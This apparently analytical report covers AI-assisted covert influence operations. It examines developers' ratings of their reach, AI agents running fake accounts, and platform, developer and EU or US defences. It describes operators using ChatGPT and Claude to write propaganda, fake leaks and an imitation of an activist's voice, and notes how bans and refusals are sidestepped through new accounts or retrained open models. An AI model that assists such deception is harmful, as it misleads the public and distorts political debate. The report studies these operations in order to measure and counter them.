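The categories rank operations by how their content spreads, not by how many people see it. Shadow Play, the pro-China network with 120 million views, ran only on YouTube, so it could fall into one of the two lowest categories. A rumour that 5,000 people saw could be rated Category Five if a president repeated it. A rating also reflects the furthest that any of the content spread, so one successful story can raise the rating of an operation whose other posts all failed.

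A rating covers everything the operation did, including articles by human staff and broadcasts on radio stations it controlled. So an operation that used a language model can be rated Category Four even if it would have received the same rating without the model.

Raters also have to use judgement and don't always apply the same standard, so a difference of one category between two operations may mean very little. Anthropic put a Malaysian network in Category Two because it found content on several platforms but no spread into authentic communities. It put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) requires "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences" for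 Category Three, a condition that the Bangladeshi case doesn't seem to meet.

Ratings can also be wrong. In October 2024 OpenAI put Stop News, a Russian operation, in Category Three, largely because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. Independent researchers and VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

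### Fake leaks and planted articles

None of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed rated above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI gave the highest ratings so far in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), with a Five for a Russian operation it calls Dark Clark and a Four for an Iranian one it calls Bogus Bylines.

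Dark Clark worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the operators use its models to create campaign content.

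The operation had a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was fictitious, but it employed real local people, who produced much of what it published. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees did their research in good faith and apparently had no idea they were working for Russians. OpenAI inferred that the Russians controlled the centre rather than just watching it, because the Russians' reports discussed pay scales and whom to hire and fire.

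The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. The evidence of spread is strongest for these fakes. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recording in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. Another recording circulated during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government officially denied this. In March, fact-checkers had already examined a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador was using shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine.

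A denial is good evidence that officials noticed a claim, but weak evidence of how many people had heard it. A government facing protests has reason to deny a rumour about the water supply quickly, even if only a few thousand people have shared it. People who had missed the rumour may then learn of it from the denial. A Five can therefore reflect the choice of subject as much as the size of the audience. It's also hard to tell what the front centre contributed, since fake recordings about water supplies can be made and spread without a think tank.

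The Iranian operation pitched articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications under the names of at least seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, draft pitches to editors and write internal reports. Antoniuk notes that one of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook. That figure is only an upper limit on how many readers the articles had through that channel, and Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also generated batches of English and Persian comments for social media, where OpenAI found relatively few likes, views or replies.

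An operation that placed about seven articles a month therefore rated two categories higher than the commercial network that published 8,913 articles on its own websites. The Iranian articles had to get past an editor, but they then appeared in front of an audience that somebody else had built. This agrees with Nimmo, who was by then at OpenAI and told KQED in 2024 that AI helps operators with volume and translation but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution.

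A state can solve that problem by using its own broadcasters. Anthropic gave a Four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose content aired daily on Radio Lengo Songo and also appeared on Telegram channels and in local news outlets. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded the station in 2017. In another Russian case, four people used Claude to prepare articles, captions and scripts for state media, including RT and several editions of Sputnik. Anthropic matched some of this output to published items, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went out on air, but couldn't tell what share of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

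### Operations that found few readers

In contrast to the Iranian operation, the Chinese operators described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) generated much of their content with ChatGPT and posted it from accounts that almost nobody followed.

The operators of one cluster posed as Americans from various backgrounds, writing comments and making comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, and it found no meaningful spread for their campaign. The second cluster attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had leaked. These accounts typically dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI put this activity in Category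 One, and most of the posts it found had little or no engagement.

The first cluster failed even though its operators were interested in reach. They had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed how Facebook's groups, hashtags, advertising and recommendations could bring new audiences, and they planned to test topics and formats repeatedly. These reports describe only a plan, and OpenAI's findings include no evidence that it worked.

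The data-centre campaign also had a subject that many Americans already cared about, and it linked to real news stories. A popular subject evidently isn't enough to reach many people when the accounts posting about it start without an audience. Recommender systems can show such posts to strangers, but they did not do so here on any scale OpenAI could detect.

A third OpenAI case lies between these extremes. In August 2026 the company exposed the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community and was supposedly based in Israel. Operators in Russia promoted it with posts and comments written by ChatGPT. Most of the posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the whole operation at the lower end of Category Three. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere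 on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

Anthropic's nine cases show the same range:

| Operation | Category | Main channels | Evidence about the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Four | Radio, Telegram, local news | Daily broadcasts; no listener figures |
| Russian state-media staff | No rating given | Websites, Telegram, television | One matched post with about 2,000 views; some text aired |
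| Three Iranian state institutions | Three | Iranian platforms and global social media | Sympathetic channels shared the content |
| Supporter of the Awami League in Bangladesh | Three | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | None beyond the accounts that posted it |
| Operation aligned with the United Arab Emirates | Three | About 300 social media accounts | No confirmed public or policy impact |
| French commercial network | Two | About 70 fake news sites, with X accounts | Little observable engagement |
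| Malaysian election platform | Two | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Counts in the millions, from the operator's own software |
| Exiled Iranian opposition movement | Two | Its own television, radio and social media | Authentic engagement unknown |
| Kenyan political posts | One | X | None found |

The Malaysian case shows why a large view count can be worthless as evidence of reach. The operator's software recorded millions of likes and views, but it also let the operator set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

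The exiled opposition movement had television, satellite and shortwave radio, but Anthropic rated it Category Two because the content stayed within the movement's own outlets and supporting accounts. Anthropic rated the Russian radio operation two categories higher, partly because other local outlets repeated its material. Owning a channel therefore doesn't guarantee a high rating. Neither case includes an audience figure, and a shortwave station could have more listeners than a local news site has readers.

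The same operation also used a method that the scale hardly measures. Its operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude imitate his style from about 8,400 of his posts, and held live conversations with his contacts. They sent one invented headline to more than 30 people at once. That is a tiny reach, but people are probably more likely to believe and act on a message from somebody they know.

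### What the models added

Anthropic's judgements of uplift in these cases are nearly all about production. In the Russian state-media case, a single employee could produce much more than they could have unaided. The Iranian institutions obtained plans, manuals and lists of targets that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. The Kenyan operator decided on the political message and had Claude turn it into batches of exactly 50 posts, so the model supplied volume and a natural tone. The Bangladeshi operator used custom software to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. Anthropic doesn't compare any of these operations with a similar one that worked without a model, or estimate how many extra people any of them reached because of Claude.

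The Russian operation that got a Five illustrates why a high rating doesn't imply a large uplift from AI. Suppose its staff spent a fifth of their time on internal reports and ChatGPT halved that. The time left for the campaign would rise from 80% to 90%, a gain of 12.5%. If reach grew in proportion to working time, which is a generous assumption, it would also rise by 12.5%. These invented numbers leave out the fake documents and audio scripts, where the model may have contributed more, though a person can write a short script about water supplies in an afternoon. OpenAI observed that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

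*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) offers a rare comparison of an influence operation before and after it adopted a language model. The operation, DCWeekly, was a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. It mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

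The result is more favourable to the model than it sounds, because journalists at other outlets wrote much of the earlier text. The site could slant their stories and publish more of them without becoming less persuasive. But a comparison over time can't rule out other causes. War broke out in Gaza within weeks of the change, which would have given any political news site more to publish and new subjects to cover.

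The study also leaves out the quantity that matters most for reach. The total effect of such a site is roughly

articles × readers per article × effect on each reader

Wack and colleagues measured the first factor and used a survey to measure the third. If the number of articles doubles but each gets half as many readers, total readership stays the same.

### Accounts run by agents

In the operations described so far, people decided what to post and mostly did the posting, sometimes with scripts. In September 2026 The New York Times reported on campaigns that handed most of this work to AI agents. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of that investigation, describes thousands of fake accounts run for state-backed groups in China and Iran and for two private firms in Israel. The developers used Chinese open models to run hundreds of agents, which opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X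 and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. American officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an online campaign.

The most detailed numbers are for IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to the investigation, it ran about 1,000 AI-powered accounts that posted about the coming Israeli elections, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides is as consistent with that explanation as with an attempt to stir up conflict.

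Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but he said they were not very successful. That is the only evidence of reach reported, and Sellek has a reason to play down the effect. Still, if his figures are right, the supply of working accounts limited the operation more than the supply of text did, since an agent can write a comment in a second.

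Reports on the Chinese and Iranian campaigns give no view counts or ratings. They do show that operators can automate the whole process, which was largely a prediction in 2025. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects such campaigns to become more common, partly because agents can look more like human users. It is not known whether the campaigns also win followers, as Schroeder and colleagues fear.

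### Who gets caught, and who keeps the score

The published cases are not a random sample of influence operations, because a model developer sees only the operations that use its own models and misses those that run an open model on their own computers. OpenAI notes that Chinese plans for what officials call "cyber special operations" emphasise such models. The operators that developers catch may therefore be the careless ones or those with the fewest resources.

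The direction of the bias depends on how investigators find their cases. Suppose that 10 out of 100 operations break out to a wide audience. A developer might detect half of the 90 small operations but only a fifth of the 10 large ones, because the large ones have their own models. It would find 45 small operations and 2 large ones, so only 4% of its cases would have broken out, compared with the true share of 10%. Journalists who follow popular rumours back to their source might find a fifth of the small operations and four fifths of the large ones. They would have 18 small cases and 8 large ones, a breakout share of 31%.

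Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones, so the ordinary operation may be smaller and less interesting than any in the table. The companies also have an interest in how their cases appear, because a developer looks effective if it stopped an operation before anybody saw the content and attracts attention if it discovered a serious threat. In the June 2026 cases, OpenAI was also a party to the dispute, since the accounts attacked the company and the data centres its industry depends on.

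Developers can't see what happens to content after it leaves their service, so they search other platforms for matching text. This works best if the operator posted the model's output unchanged. In one Russian state-media case, Anthropic found a single exact match, with about 2,000 views, while slightly different versions of the headline appeared elsewhere. If an editor rewrites every draft, a search will find little, so counts of exact matches can understate the audience. Bans can also lead to underestimates, because nobody learns how large the operation would have become.

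The operators' own records, by contrast, tend to overstate their success, because staff who report to a superior or sell a service to a client have reason to exaggerate. The developer sees these reports because the operators used its model to help write them. Bot Mutiny cites NPR reporting that operatives in the October cases said news outlets had picked up their false stories. Such claims need independent support, which the fact-checks and official denials provide for at least some of the Russian fakes.

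Operators can also understate their reach, though this is rarer than exaggerating it. A company may, for example, deny having run a campaign at all. In both cases, the most useful evidence comes from people outside the operation, such as an editor who published an article or an official who had to answer a rumour.

### The dispute over impact

Researchers studying the same kinds of operations disagree about how much AI has changed them. In 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of Graphika emphasised cheap content and small audiences. DiResta gives more weight to gains in quantity and quality, and others point to new channels such as chatbots.

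The newer cases suggest that AI content is not always low quality. About a dozen publications accepted articles that Iranian operators had polished with ChatGPT, so their editors presumably thought the writing was good enough. Those operators put effort into each article, while the people running the Chinese accounts asked for short comments in bulk. The average quality of everything investigators find will mostly reflect the second kind of operation, because it produces far more posts.

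Graphika's finding about audiences has held up better. In nearly all the cases from 2026, posts from the operation's own social media accounts attracted little attention, even in the Iranian operation rated Four. The exceptions depended on somebody else's publication, an existing broadcaster, a large Telegram channel or a rumour alarming enough for people to pass on.

Low engagement would be stronger evidence of failure if ordinary posts did much better. The average link on Twitter in Goel and colleagues' data had 1.3 sharers, so most human posts also go nowhere. An operator who publishes thousands of articles may be content if one succeeds. Suppose each article independently has the same chance p of breaking out. The chance that none of n articles does so is

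(1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the French network's 8,913 articles had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of breaking out, there would still be a 5% chance that none did. The absence of any known breakout therefore makes a much higher rate unlikely, but it can't rule out 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of no breakout would be about 41%. The evidence against rare successes is even weaker because articles on the same sites don't succeed or fail independently, and Anthropic stopped the network early.

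The two sides also use different measures of impact. None of these cases demonstrates a change in opinions. But if impact includes the time that officials and journalists spend on a false story, the Bolivian recording had an impact whether or not anyone believed it. That standard is easier to meet, and operations met it before language models existed. In 2016, Russian Facebook pages set off protests in Houston, which were the kind of concrete action that Category Six describes. A rise in ratings since 2024 is therefore not enough to show that AI has made operations more effective. Investigators would also need to rate operations from the same years that didn't use AI, and to find both kinds in the same way.

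## Defences by platforms, model developers and regulators

An influence operation has to write its posts, open accounts, collect early reactions, get its posts recommended and get people to repost them. Model developers can interfere mainly with the writing, while platforms can interfere with all the later steps. Most of the good measurements concern reposting, because researchers can show a prompt to randomly chosen people or track a post after a correction appears underneath it.

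### Writing the text

A developer can ban customers who misuse its model, warn other companies and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusing is fairly easy when a request reveals its purpose, such as one for 50 posts by invented voters. It is much harder when someone pastes in one post and asks for a livelier version, because nearly everyone who does that has an ordinary reason.

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, looked for such requests in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. After strict filtering they found 53. The most common topics were marketing (14) and news (11), and the most common platform was LinkedIn. The collection can't show how common misuse is, because its users had agreed to let researchers record their conversations, which a covert operator would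 be unlikely to do.

Suppose that one in 100 rewriting requests comes from an influence operation, and that a filter blocks 90% of those but also wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it blocks 90 from operations and 495 from everybody else, so 85% of the blocked requests come from legitimate users. These numbers are invented, but the real share of requests from operations is probably well below 1%, which would push that 85% higher.

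Even a better filter could not always tell a covert operator from a resident, since both may submit the same complaint about electricity bills. The account's other activity is more revealing. In the exposed cases, operators also asked for reports to their superiors and batches of comments in different people's voices. Developers can weigh months of such activity before banning an account, but they have to decide whether to refuse a request based on one conversation.

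A ban works until the operator opens another account or switches to an open model, and Musser's cost estimates suggest that switching is cheap. The developer of a model that anyone can download has no account to ban or conversations to review, and can't recall the model after release. The model may still refuse some requests, but whoever runs it can retrain it to comply. Zhao and colleagues' experiment used open models, so controls on commercial services would not have affected it.

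Warnings between model developers and platforms are useful because developers see an operation's prompts and platforms see its accounts. At least two images in X's August 2026 disclosure of a Chinese network had already appeared in OpenAI's June report on the data-centre campaign, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). The two companies probably found parts of the same campaign, though the overlap doesn't show that OpenAI's report led X to the accounts.

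Developers also test models before release, mostly for persuasion and refusals. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. A model could stay below a threshold for changing beliefs and still write posts that people repost more often. The system cards that developers publish with new models typically report how often a model refuses requests that testers recognise as harmful, which don't include neutral requests for a catchier post.

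### Finding accounts that act together

Searching for identical text fails when every account words the message differently, and searching for AI-written text is a poor replacement. In a study by Joos and colleagues, 214 participants could tell AI-edited posts from human-written ones only 49% of the time, which is about chance. Software can do better, but correctly identifying a post as AI-written isn't evidence of an influence operation, because many honest people also write with AI.

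Group behaviour is more informative because unrelated accounts are unlikely to coincide repeatedly. Suppose two such accounts have a 1% chance of sharing the same link within the same hour. If the occasions are independent, the chance of this happening five times out of five is one in 10 billion. A platform with 200,000 accounts has about 20 billion pairs to compare, so it would expect only two such pairs by chance, however their posts are worded.

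However, real users, such as members of a fan club or a protest movement, also post the same links at the same time, and a rule based only on timing would punish them. Platforms can check their suspicions against IP addresses, login patterns and device information, which outsiders can't see. These signals may show that the accounts are linked and which country they are run from. But DiResta (2026) points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that they don't always establish who runs the accounts or whether a government gave the orders.

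X announced on 27 August 2026 that it had identified a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. The announcement, which got 3.2 million views, included screenshots but named no accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked the announcement by searching an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, at least 59 of which had no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

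Linvill called the episode a "non-story", but it may also be an example of enforcement that worked. If X suspended the accounts within days, it acted before they could gain followers, so the suspensions removed almost no existing reach but prevented an unknown amount of future reach. Linvill's search covered only one hashtag, and X has not explained what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

Before the 2022 US midterm elections, Twitter removed six networks that it linked to China and Iran. According to DiResta, the networks had produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. In October 2026, X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). These totals don't measure how much reach the removals prevented.

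### Limits on accounts and identity checks

Limits on new accounts make it harder to replace the ones a platform removes, but they leave older accounts in place. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, quotes a January post in which Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government had a pool of 5–10 million accounts that predated his restrictions on signing up. If he was right, and all 200,000 accounts in the bot farm came from that pool, X removed 2–4% of it. The restrictions may still have raised the price of working accounts. IntelEye, the Israeli company with AI-run accounts, found that only about a tenth of the accounts it had bought worked.

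A platform could go further and require identity documents, which would make thousands of fake accounts expensive to maintain. But this requirement would also endanger people who need anonymity, including Chinese dissidents, whose searches for news of protests already return large amounts of pornography from spam accounts. A milder rule would require proof of identity only from users who want their posts recommended to strangers.

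Neither rule would stop an operation that works through real people, because an influencer with a real name and following would pass any identity check. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren describe 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which a Russian campaign spread with the help of social media influencers. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

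### Early reactions and recommendations

Platforms can remove fake reactions before their ranking models learn from them. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts to reduce automated replies and fake engagement, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Nobody appears to have measured how such removals affect the reach of the posts the accounts promoted.

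A platform can also decline to recommend posts from accounts that it doesn't yet trust. In the earlier invented example, recommendations to strangers doubled R, the average number of further sharers per sharer, from 0.3 to 0.6. Ending those recommendations would reduce the expected number of sharers from 2.5 to 1.4, a fall of 43%. Keeping them but cutting the repost probability by 10% would reduce the expected number only to 2.2. But the restriction would limit honest new users as much as fake accounts.

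*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses a model fitted to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022 to simulate three interventions: reminders to think about accuracy, short lessons about manipulation, and a switch to a chronological feed. In the simulations, all three reduced engagement, but only the chronological feed spread users' attention over more sources and made the audiences of different sources overlap more.

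The model is less useful for judging defences against covert accounts. It assumes that users retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, but a new covert account needs the recommender system to show its posts to users who have never retweeted it.

### Prompts before sharing

Friction is an extra step that a user must take before sharing a post. It lowers the repost probability, which better wording tries to raise. Suppose a language model's wording has raised R from 0.8 to 0.88, as in the earlier example. Friction that cuts the repost probability by 10% brings R down to

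0.88 × 0.9 = 0.792

and the expected number of sharers falls from 8.3 to 1/(1 − 0.792) = 4.8. That is slightly fewer than the 5 sharers the post would have had with its old wording and no friction.

The same friction slows everybody else's posts too:

| Post | Expected sharers without friction | Expected sharers with friction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording (R = 0.8) | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Improved wording (R = 0.88) | 8.3 | 4.8 |

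With friction, a legitimate post with ordinary wording loses 29% of its sharers. The post improved by the language model still gets 35% more sharers than the ordinary one, down from 67% more without friction. In a typical cascade, a legitimate post loses only about 3% of its sharers to friction.

Requiring one extra click before sharing a post could realistically cut sharing by around 10%. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) showed 3,501 American Twitter users two false and two true political tweets during the 2022 midterm campaign and asked whether they would like to share one. Without any intervention, 28% shared a false tweet and 30% a true one. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to one of four interventions.

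| Intervention | Change in sharing of false tweets (points) | Change in sharing of true tweets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One extra click to confirm | −3.6 | No effect |
| Warning that false news is circulating | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| Offer of a fact-check of the false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| Request to judge the tweets first | −14.1 | No effect |

The extra click therefore reduced false sharing by 13%, and the other interventions reduced it by 41–50%. Participants could share only one tweet, so some who decided against a false tweet after the warning may have shared a true one instead. People scrolling through a feed would more often share nothing. The gains also depend on the posts being false, so a warning that makes readers think about accuracy would be less effective against an operation that links to real news stories, as the data-centre campaign did.

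In October 2020, Twitter added friction across its whole platform by prompting users to add a comment before they retweeted. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, compared retweets of American news outlets before and after the change, using more than 160,000 tweets. Retweets fell by over 15% on average. Outlets with a poor record for accuracy lost no more than the others, so the prompt reduced news sharing in general rather than false news in particular. Visits to the outlets' websites from Twitter also fell. The change came two weeks before a presidential election, when news sharing was unstable, but Ershov and Morales tested several other explanations and rejected them.

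Accuracy reminders interfere less with sharing, but they also achieve less. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two large randomised tests of reminders shown as advertisements. In the Facebook test, which covered 33 million users, people who had shared misinformation the week before were 2.6% less likely to do so again within an hour of seeing a reminder than their counterparts in the control group. The test found no detectable effect over the full three weeks, in which users saw about three reminders. On Twitter, showing previous misinformation sharers about three reminders a day for more than a week reduced the proportion who shared low-quality content by 3.7–6.3%.

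*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports that a video campaign about emotional manipulation, aimed at 967,640 X users, produced no meaningful change in sharing. The researchers suspect that X's imprecise ad targeting obscured any effect. They also found that different time windows and statistical methods could produce opposite, statistically significant results from the same data, which is a good reason to distrust small effects in field tests that didn't fix their analysis beforehand.

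Prompts shown at the moment of sharing look stronger in surveys. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), 66% to 78% of participants who had chosen to share disinformation still did so after a prompt, depending on the type of prompt. Part of the drop in sharing may come from asking people the same question twice.

### Crowd-written notes

A Community Note on X slows the spread of only the post it corrects. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which users had proposed notes. The researchers compared each of the 6,757 posts on which a note appeared with similar posts that had none, weighted to match its growth before the note. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected from this comparison.

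Reposts per view therefore fell by about 38%. In the simple formula for spread, that drop in repost probability reduces views by 13.5% if R was about 0.29 beforehand, which is close to the 0.23 of the average Twitter cascade. The match may be partly luck, since the formula ignores recommendations and these posts were unusually popular, but it helps explain why views fell so little when reposts halved.

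Counting everything that happened before the notes appeared, the reductions shrink to 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. Most of the loss comes from delay:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in reposts over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

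Notes take a median of 17 hours to reach enough agreement to be published, according to research cited in *GitSearch* (2026), and most never reach it. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports a publication rate of around 11.5%, and in *Better with Experience* (2026) only 10.1% of 48,295 notes on health posts were rated helpful. In the 2023 data, 16.9% of the posts with a proposed note ended up with a published one. If those posts were as popular as the rest, notes prevented only about 2% of the reposts that the 40,078 posts would otherwise have had. Coverage is probably even lower for posts from influence operations, since hardly anybody proposes a note for a post that few people have seen.

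Notes also reduced later reposts less for text-only posts (37.9%) than for posts with a single picture (50.7%), so the defence is weaker for the kind of post that a language model writes on its own. This comparison doesn't show that the lack of a picture caused the difference, because the two kinds of post also differ in subject and audience.

X now accepts Community Notes from AI writers, which should shorten the delay before notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites an analysis in which raters found a larger share of AI-written notes helpful than of human-written ones. But *Better with Experience* points out that writing notes faster doesn't speed up the rating. The raters also need monitoring, since a small, very active group can affect how stable the outcomes are, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of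 Community Notes* (2026).

The evidence on whether community notes work is mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and a later one by the same researchers in which notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. These results could both be right if notes work on the posts that get them but appear too late, or too rarely, to change total engagement with misinformation.

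A fact-checking note on a post has little effect on the account that published it. Users whose posts receive notes keep their followers, according to *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025), and *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) finds that they keep posting much as before. Their later posts drew fewer replies, mainly in the first week. An operation with an established account can therefore keep its audience for the next post even if a note undermines one.

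### AI labels

Labels that identify AI-written text have had inconsistent effects. Joos and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant. A larger experiment from 2024 found no significant effect of AI labels on how accurate or credible people thought a text was. In He and colleagues' advertising test on Weibo, posts that disclosed ChatGPT's involvement drew more responses. These studies measured different things, but none gives much reason to expect a label to stop people from reposting.

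Joos and colleagues found that AI editing had no detectable effect on trust when posts were unlabelled. Participants gave higher ratings to posts in which the model had added an idea that the author hadn't supplied. A label might alert readers to such additions, but it wouldn't show who was behind the account, which is what an influence operation hides. Labels would also apply to an honest refugee who used a model to improve her English, but not to a covert campaign with human writers.

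### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable measures against them. The assessment must cover deliberate manipulation through fake or automated use. Platforms must also undergo independent audits, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. As Pisani and colleagues note, platforms must offer users at least one recommender option that isn't based on profiling, such as a chronological feed.

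The Act doesn't set a limit on how far an influence operation may spread, and it doesn't require platforms to remove false statements that are legal. A platform can choose among friction, notes, account removals and changes to its recommender system if it can justify the choice.

The Digital Services Act's rules on data may matter more for measuring reach. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data to study systemic risks. In principle, they could obtain the exposure records that most studies of reposts lack. Platforms must also give qualified researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including its failure to provide that access. Another breach concerned X's blue check marks, which users could buy without X meaningfully verifying who they were.

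The voluntary code of practice for the EU's AI Act, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should assess and reduce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The chapter covering these risks applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than a very large amount of computation. The models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment are far too small to qualify.

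The AI Act also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An organisation that already lies about who it is has little reason to comply, though honest publishers can do so easily.

### The American position and the free-speech dispute

American law leaves less room for such duties. Guriev and colleagues describe content moderation through regulation as unconstitutional in the United States, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its feed as protected expression. Platforms may add friction or remove networks voluntarily, but a law requiring them to demote certain political posts would face serious constitutional obstacles.

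The government has also stopped much of its monitoring. It has dismantled the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda. Sarah Rogers, the department's under secretary for public diplomacy, accuses the centre of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, meaning that officials had private groups ask platforms to suppress speech the government couldn't suppress itself.

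DiResta, who helped run the research partnership, replies that the centre sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what they received. She writes that none of the tips asked anyone to censor anything. She is defending her own work, but the figures are specific and she links to the full documents. Even so, a company may feel pressure to act on a polite tip from a government that regulates it. Publishing every such tip would let outsiders judge them for themselves.

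Critics also object to measures that involve no government. The blog Naked Capitalism, introducing a column by Ershov and Morales, complained that they never considered whether Twitter's prompt amounted to "a soft form of censorship". The usual defence is that users could still share whatever they liked with one more step, but a 15% fall in retweets is a real loss for a publisher. Although the prompt was neutrally worded, it affected left-wing outlets more. They lost about 20% of their retweets while right-wing outlets lost about 5%, probably because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt.

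Action against fake accounts avoids some of these problems because it depends on who is behind a post, not on whether the post is true. But it can also damage a legitimate argument. The suspended accounts in X's August case claimed that data centres raise electricity prices, and TechSpot cites findings by Bloomberg and Goldman Sachs that prices have risen. Almost nobody saw the bots' posts, but an American who makes the same complaint may now look like a Chinese bot.

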